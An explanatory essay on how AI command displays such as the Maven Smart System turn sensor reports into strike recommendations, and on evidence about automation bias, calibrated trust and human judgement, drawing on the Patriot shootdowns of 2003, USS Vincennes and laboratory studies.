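# AI Command Displays and Soldiers' Judgement in Lethal Decisions

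## How an AI display turns sensor reports into a strike decision

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends a target or an action, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, contrast these older tools with machine-learning systems, which find statistical patterns in large amounts of data and often produce outputs that are hard to trace back to their inputs. They also caution against the word "support", because such a system can reduce a person's role as well as assist it.

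The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project founded in 2017 that at first sorted through drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. It had more than 100,000 users that month, up from about 50,000 in January, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of that growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began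 on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

Defense One (2026) summarises Maven's functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. Soldiers see all of this on a command display, a screen that shows merged reports, marked positions and the system's recommendations. Following one target through the display is the easiest way to see how it affects a decision.

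In this invented example, a drone films a long truck under netting in a walled yard at the edge of a town. The truck may be a missile launcher or a rig for drilling water wells, which has much the same outline when its mast lies flat.

### From the camera to the target list

**Detection.** A computer-vision model, trained on many labelled images, scores how closely the truck in the video matches the patterns it has learned for "launcher". Maven's screens show a potential target inside a yellow box. The analyst sees the box and a label. A second truck half a kilometre down the road scored just under the threshold, so it has no box and the analyst has little reason to look at it. People will look at little of what the model passes over. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

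**Fusion.** Next the software combines the truck sighting with other information about the same place. The result, called a fused picture, is a single map or record that draws on many sensors and databases. Suppose there are three other reports: a radio transmission intercepted nearby, a database record that lists the yard as a store for a missile unit, and a note from an allied intelligence service that names the same yard. Real systems combine far more. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. One specialist quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) called Maven "essentially an overlay" on all these feeds.

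Merging sensor reports in one display saves a lot of time. Analysts used to consult disconnected systems and even carry printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled spending 97 per cent of the time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Faster merging also protects people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

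When a display merges reports, it tends to drop each report's age and source. Suppose the allied note is based on the American database record, which the ally received last year. The map shows two reports, just as it would if they were independent. If an analyst starts at even odds that the yard belongs to the missile unit, and each report is four times more likely to appear if it does, two independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. An analyst who treats the reports as independent would then put the chance of being wrong at about one in seventeen, when it is one in five. Independent verification means checking a report against evidence that does not come from the same source or record, and a fused picture can make a yard look verified when nobody has done this.

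Maven lets an analyst switch between sensor types without leaving the map, so the underlying sensor data is often a few clicks away. Whether anyone looks at it depends on habit and how much time they have.

**Classification.** Someone now has to decide what the truck is. According to Defense One, Maven checks open and secret sources against each other at this stage, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, add further analysis. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. In the invented case, a model might show that the truck has returned to the yard four nights in a row.

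Maven's AI models changed during 2026. The system ran on Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on Claude's military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build applications choose their own models (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

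A person then confirms or rejects the label. Maven's design includes this human validation, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. The screen might show the truck as a "possible launcher" with a score of 78 per cent, but once someone confirms the label, the next person sees a launcher. The display never showed "drilling rig" because nobody had entered it as a possibility.

**Nominating** a target means proposing it for attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a possible list in which each entry gives a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. A list with these details can restore some of the information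 that was hidden when the sensor reports were fused.

Suppose the truck ranks fourth. The officer reading the list sees the rank and perhaps the sources, but not the sites that ranked too low to be listed or how the software weighed value against ease of confirmation. The memo gives the example of a system that learns in training to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and the ranked list is the clearest example. It is much easier for an officer to reject the fourth entry than to notice that something else should have been fourth.

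### From the list to the strike

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target, and the system ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For the truck, it proposes a jet 11 minutes away.

**Legal and collateral-damage review.** "Collateral damage" is harm to civilians and civilian property around a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool for this step, which the company's engineers demonstrated in June 2025. The tool searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. It always checks the No Strike List, a global register of protected civilian sites. The user chooses what other data to add, how wide to make the circle and how many times to run the check. Because the register can be out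 of date, Palantir proposes adding newer material, such as phone locations, social media posts and photographs from aid groups, which a targeting officer can confirm or reject.

For example, a search within 300 metres of the truck might return two houses, and the software would estimate the harm to them. It would miss a clinic 340 metres away, as well as a clinic inside the circle that opened in the spring and is in none of the data the user selected. The screen would look the same as if neither clinic existed. A result of "no further concerns" means only that the search found nothing more within that radius in the selected lists, and a reviewer who did not set up the search may not know which lists those were. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

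A military lawyer also reviews the case. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's sketch, the target is about to move, an analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the only munition available has a larger blast. The system updates its estimate, and the commander and the lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance of losing the target. The software supplies the numbers for this decision, but it can't decide how many civilian lives the launcher is worth. The answer also depends on the truck being a launcher, which everyone assumes by this stage.

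At the approval stage, the commander sees a marked truck, a proposed weapon, an estimate of harm and a lawyer's opinion. The commander will know about the 78 per cent figure, the unexamined second truck and the shared origin of two of the reports only if somebody passed that information up or the commander goes looking for it.

People may have little time to examine each target. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is a drop from about four hours of labour per strike, assuming ten eight-hour working days, to 14.4 seconds. These are a vendor's figures for planning, and they don't measure review time, the time a person spends examining one proposed target before approving or rejecting it. Other people may examine each target before or after the planner does, but a planner working at that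 pace can't have read much about any one target. Headcount has also fallen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the additional people in the earlier cell were catching errors or mostly moving data. Stanley's description of the old way, with people "literally moving detections left and right", suggests that much of their work was moving data.

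Maven lets the user order the attack and watch its effects from the same screen, through the same sensors. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, recounts an example from a Palantir representative in which the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. A pilot in that position sees coordinates and a cue, and relies on everyone earlier in the chain to have correctly identified the target as a launcher. After the strike, the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. If the original label was wrong and the damage report repeats it by recording "launcher destroyed", the error enters the database too.

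### Recommending, selecting and controlling

The software in this story never decided to attack, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone activates it. Sankar makes the same distinction when he describes targeting as a process and denies that AI picks the targets. US policy on autonomy in weapons also uses this distinction, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the policy therefore leaves out decision-support systems.

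Rozouvan reports that in parts of Palantir's software, a person approves a target and the system then makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop and that the software can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. Without that one approval, the same equipment would come close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, so what the approval consists of matters a great deal.

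Formal approval is the click, signature or spoken order that authorises a strike, whereas human control is a person's real ability to understand, change or stop a use of force. In the case of the truck, a test of control is whether the commander could find out that two reports share an origin, send the drone round for another look, and call the jet back after saying yes. A commander who can do these things has control even if the approval takes ten seconds, but one who can do none of them is giving only formal approval. An opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus argues that a person who sees only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide "is not exercising meaningful independent judgment". That seems right, but it leaves open how many Maven users are in that position.

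### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, as when the analyst confirms "launcher" although a careful look at the video would show drill pipe stacked on the truck bed. It can also lead a person to miss what the machine did not flag, as when the reviewer overlooks the new clinic because no marker sits on it. The second kind of error is harder to catch because there is no recommendation on record to disagree with.

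People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when its record warrants following it. An analyst who saw the software mark a bus as a launcher last week may reject a correct label today, and the launcher then fires. Civilians can also die if the analyst dismisses a warning about people in the next building.

Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system only as much as its actual accuracy warrants. Suppose the vision model is right 95 times in 100 over open desert and 60 times in 100 over towns, where netting and sheds cause errors. A soldier with calibrated trust would accept most of the desert labels after a glance and treat a label in town as little more than a reason to look. To do this, the soldier must know how often the system has been wrong in similar conditions, which the display may not show. The soldier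 also needs experience with a system that stays the same long enough to learn, and Maven's language models changed in the middle of a war. Michael said that the new ones have "different attributes depending on the mission". Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, writing for the Washington Institute in November 2026, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They might learn this in the standard eight-hour operator course that the Army began developing in 2026, according to its *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

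### The duties to verify and to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian person or object. They must also refrain from attacking if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Even after approval, an attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these duties customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

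"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A command display can strengthen or weaken the case that a check is feasible. If the date of a database record is two clicks away, checking it is feasible in a way that it was not when the record was in a filing system on another continent. But if 300 targets are waiting, a commander may say that two clicks for each would take more time than the battle allows.

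In the truck example, the jet is four minutes away when the drone's video shows the mast going up and men starting to feed pipe into the ground. The display still labels the truck a "launcher". The law now requires someone to stop the attack, but that will happen only if someone is watching the video and is willing to use it to challenge the label, the rank and the approvals already given. The three views in this debate disagree about whether soldiers in that position still judge for themselves, and about whether that depends on the display, the soldier's training, or the pace and rules that commanders impose.

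## The view that AI displays weaken soldiers' judgement

Most people who hold this view accept that a human will keep approving strikes but worry that the approval will come to mean very little. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kahn (2025) writes that relying on a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security".

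Lawyers have a related complaint. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons, while decision-support systems have received comparatively little scrutiny. They reject the idea that such software is simply an aid. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), argues that over-reliance on computer models "risks displacing the contextual, qualitative judgement" the law requires when weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the Red Cross (ICRC) law and policy blog, calls the systems' flaws "a permanent fact which cannot be ignored".

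These authors don't all agree on whether anyone can fix the problem. The political scientist Ingvild Bode, in the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes "distributed agency", in which people and machines share in making decisions at many points across networked systems. Bode doubts that this is a straightforward problem with a solution. Kahn is more hopeful, because armed forces can test their systems and train their users in ways that a company selling software to the public can't.

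The case rests on psychology, and much of the evidence is older than AI targeting.

### Searching less once there is an answer

An analyst who sees a yellow box marked "launcher" has less reason to check the truck bed for drill pipe. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a similar idea in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the fullest account.

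Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

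| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | missed 2.44 | missed 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | followed 3.92 | had no instruction |
| All 100 events | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for people without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Yet they did better overall, because the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about six fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on roughly one event in five. That calculation treats every error as equally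 bad, which is reasonable for gauges but not for a target list, where one wrong approval may kill a drilling crew.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, but they still relied on it. So telling soldiers that a system makes mistakes may not do much to reduce their reliance on it.

A second experiment, with 144 students, supports that suspicion. Skitka's team tried adding a second crew member, ordering people to verify every instruction, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. None of these reduced errors. Teaching people beforehand about the two kinds of automation error cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of events they missed.

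Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

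Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A soldier who honestly tells investigators about checking a target may likewise be remembering a check that never took place.

### The first answer and the missing ones

Anchoring means letting the first number or answer pull later judgements towards it. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, applies this idea in *The Triage Trap* to the confidence scores on targeting screens. An analyst who sees a truck labelled "possible launcher, 78 per cent" may lower the figure to 65 without asking what else the truck could be.

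Talbert's main concern is the problem already seen with ranked target lists, where the software filters out alternatives before the commander sees the list. Talbert calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, because a commander who is more sceptical of the recommendation still won't see the missing options.

Talbert's example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system watched a hotel's cameras for a person playing a target. The person slipped out of a side exit with head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted better matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. This is one anecdote, and a human did catch the error, but the analyst went back to the footage only because another sensor had suggested that the target was gone.

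The right answer for the analyst looking at the truck was "I don't know", but AI advice may also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

### Vigilance and lost skill

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked the Army's research laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air defence system since the late 1970s.

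Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that automation turns an operator into a monitor, and that people are very poor at monitoring. When a system is nearly always right, nearly every check finds nothing, so people check less. When something does go wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

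Hawley also argues that people who stop doing a task by hand lose the skill, and with it the ability to tell when the machine is doing the task badly. A targeting analyst could lose the skill of reading raw video, or of noticing that two reports sound suspiciously alike. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system got worse at diagnosis without it.

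The military evidence that automation causes skill loss is less clear. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". It attributed this to 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles. Automation may have made that narrow training look sufficient, but narrow training can also erode skills without automation.

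Armed forces also do not seem to be measuring the problem. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' thinking. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the rush to field the tools might explain the lack of monitoring.

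### One click to approve

Talbert writes that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, "approval becomes the default". Talbert does not measure this effect, but it would matter a great deal when approvals take 20 seconds, as has been reported in Gaza.

Objecting can also put a commander's career at risk. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, compares two commanders who both turn out to be wrong. The one who followed personal judgement may look reckless, while the one who followed the AI system's recommendation can say that it was the most advanced tool available. Hay calls this "passing the buck". Unlike inattention, it gives even a commander with serious doubts a reason to approve the recommendation.

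### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. People who fear AI displays often cite this case because it happened in combat. Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the results as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

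**The Tornado.** Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. On a Patriot crew's screen it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what they could check:

- The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as "identification friend or foe". No answer came. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, which its own crew did not know about.
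- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the traffic around them.

The Patriot crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

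Talbert writes that Patriot crews trusted the computer over "contradicting human observations", but the British summary mentions no such observations in this case. The crew did run a check, and the result agreed with the display because a broken transponder, like an enemy missile, sends no signal. They had no independent verification and no training in spotting false alarms.

After the Tornado incident, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that they could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher that came to ready would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor used its own seeker to home in on a US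 Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the F/A-18 case, nobody intended to approve a launch, so it is closer to an accident with an autonomous weapon. The Tornado case is a better comparison for a command display because a crew looked at a label and chose to act on it.

Later reviews blamed different things. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the routes planners had given returning aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who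 gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war. It noted that Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At those numbers, even a classifier that mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

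*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the fault further back, to a "considerable disconnect" between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. That may well explain the origin of the fault, but it doesn't explain why crews acted on it when it appeared. The British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley agree that they did so because the Army had taught them to trust the machine. Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, which a member of the Army's investigating team said years later had "predicted everything that happened".

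### Wrong answers from language models

Patriot's software followed fixed rules. Maven now includes large language models, which explain their answers fluently. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how people respond when such models give wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that seems right at first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

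People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it four times out of five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the machine's answer instead of forming one's own. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by nearly 12 percentage points, and that confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers grew.

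In one further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not clearly change how often people followed wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy all round. Among regular users of the chatbot, accuracy on puzzles the chatbot got wrong fell from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent. In another experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned straight away whether each one was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, but still followed most of it.

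The confidence scores in this research suggest that people mostly believed the AI's wrong answers. Washington Technology wrote that they relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", but the experiments don't show that. Chatbots usually get such puzzles right, so trusting one may be a sensible habit that the researchers exploited by rigging the chatbot. But most of these puzzles take only a little arithmetic to check.

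Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn from experience with a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

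When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong was no less persuasive than the one that had always been right (48 per cent against 38 per cent). In another of the experiments, participants went along with language models more often than with human advisers (83 per cent against 65 per cent).

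The feedback result is the most worrying one for targeting. An officer whose damage reports repeat the original labels is like the participants who got no feedback, except that the record on the officer's screen appears to show success.

### From the laboratory to combat

No one in these experiments was deciding whether to kill someone. Students working for course credit have little reason to concentrate, unlike soldiers, who have months of training and know how serious a mistake would be. Hay thinks the danger is real but concedes that the Army can't assume civilian findings will apply on the battlefield.

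The airline pilots who shut down healthy engines were trained professionals, which partly answers this objection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, likewise concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias "even with highly trained users such as pilots". Higher stakes might help, but Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The pilots who double-checked more were those who already felt accountable. If soldiers are like these pilots, a rule that makes the approving officer responsible will improve checking less than intended, and the officer's own sense of duty will matter more.

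Combat also adds pressures that the students did not face. Hay lists fatigue, danger and broken communications, all of which push people towards quick answers, and wants the Army to compare exhausted and rested units in experiments at its combat training centres. The laboratory studies, however, made their machines fail unusually often. Skitka's aid failed on 12 per cent of events and Shaw and Nave's chatbot on about half. A good targeting system might fail less often. Soldiers would then have fewer errors to catch but, if Hawley is right about vigilance, would be less likely to catch each one.

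The Patriot cases prove that over-trust can kill in war, but two shootdowns are too few to show how often it happens, and they leave out the times when a crew doubted the screen and held fire. Experiments on soldiers and cadets are a better guide to how common the problem is. The older research makes it hard to argue that training and good intentions are enough on their own. The pilots had both, and as far as anyone has shown, so did the crew that fired on the Tornado.

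## The view that trained soldiers keep their judgement and machines can improve it

People who hold this view accept that automation bias exists, but they doubt that the bias seen in students using a joystick carries over to a soldier who is about to kill someone. They also think critics forget how badly people can decide without machines.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that scholars have repeated the worry that soldiers will rubber-stamp machine recommendations so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", despite little evidence from targeting itself. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, cites research on algorithm aversion suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a lot is at stake, as it is in an air strike. An experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no automation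 bias in decisions about strikes, though Shereshevsky warns against relying heavily on a single study.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example of this wariness. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants into fighter cockpits some years ago, at least one pilot was convinced the tool was dangerous and switched it off before it could help. That pilot wasn't deferring to a machine, but the anecdote leaves out whether the tool really was dangerous. Switching off a good tool would also be poor judgement.

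### Learning when to trust the machine

In the better version of this view, soldiers need calibrated trust, because wariness alone would lead them to reject good advice. The vision model in the truck example is right 95 per cent of the time over desert and 60 per cent over towns. Suppose that an analyst working alone is right 80 per cent of the time in both places, and that half the trucks are in towns. An analyst who always accepted the model's label would be right 77.5 per cent of the time, and one who always ignored it would be right 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who followed it over desert and ignored it over towns would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, more often than either the person or the machine alone.

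To get that benefit, the analyst has to know where the model is weak. Lauren Kahn thinks armed forces can teach this. In a 2024 experiment, Kahn and the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. But the participants were members of the public, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing that a particular model confuses drilling rigs with launchers.

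Jones and colleagues found that feedback protects people from a bad adviser, which also supports the case for training. An army can provide feedback on a training range, where instructors know what every truck is, but in war feedback comes late, if at all.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

People can also make a lethal mistake when the machine's information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles.

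Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 a.m., and the ship's missiles destroyed it about seven minutes later. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes the radio codes on the ship's data tapes and those the crew reported. The heights and speeds below come from Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, which compares leaked Aegis data with the Pentagon's first announcement.

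| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and first announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,500 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 400 miles an hour | 520 miles an hour |
| Identification signal | A civilian code, sent continuously | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The official investigation concluded that the crew had misread good data. But the computer may have contributed to their belief that the plane was diving. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner began as 4474. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer then changed the airliner's number to 4131, which a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The swapped numbers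 wouldn't explain the F-14 code, but *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats them as one possible explanation for the mistake.

The screen made the error hard to catch. The main Aegis display did not show speed or height, so operators had to call them up separately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. They were doing this during a gun battle, with bullets hitting the hull and the ship leaning at 32 degrees. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigation exonerated Aegis, but also that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of proposals to modify its displays. Those proposals suggest that the displays contributed to the error.

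Captain Carlson of the Sides, a ship without the Aegis system, correctly judged the plane to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and showed no F-14 radar emissions. Carlson didn't pass this on, assuming that the Vincennes had a better picture because its system was more advanced. A message might have come too late anyway, since the crew of the Sides seems to have settled the question only seconds before the launch.

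Training did not prevent the crew's mistake either. While preparing for the deployment, the crew had earned an "outstanding" rating in anti-aircraft warfare, the highest available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*. Congress's auditors complained that the Navy's operational tests of Aegis had never put crews under realistic stress, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported. That may help to explain why such a highly rated crew made the mistake.

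The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado believed a wrong label, but the Vincennes crew had the right data available and still reached the wrong conclusion. A system that put "climbing, civilian code" beside the track might have prevented the launch, which is an argument for machine help. It is harder to say whether Rogers would have believed it with the ship under fire. The Vincennes case gives much less support to the idea that trained people keep their judgement, and it can't show how people perform without machines, because this crew had the most advanced display of its day.

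### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They are the best-known tests of the claim that AI improves military planning.

The second, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas that summer. Six company teams and one military team watched battle management crews choose weapons for targets without machine help, then had two weeks to build tools for the job. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and that its accuracy was "on par with human performance". One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

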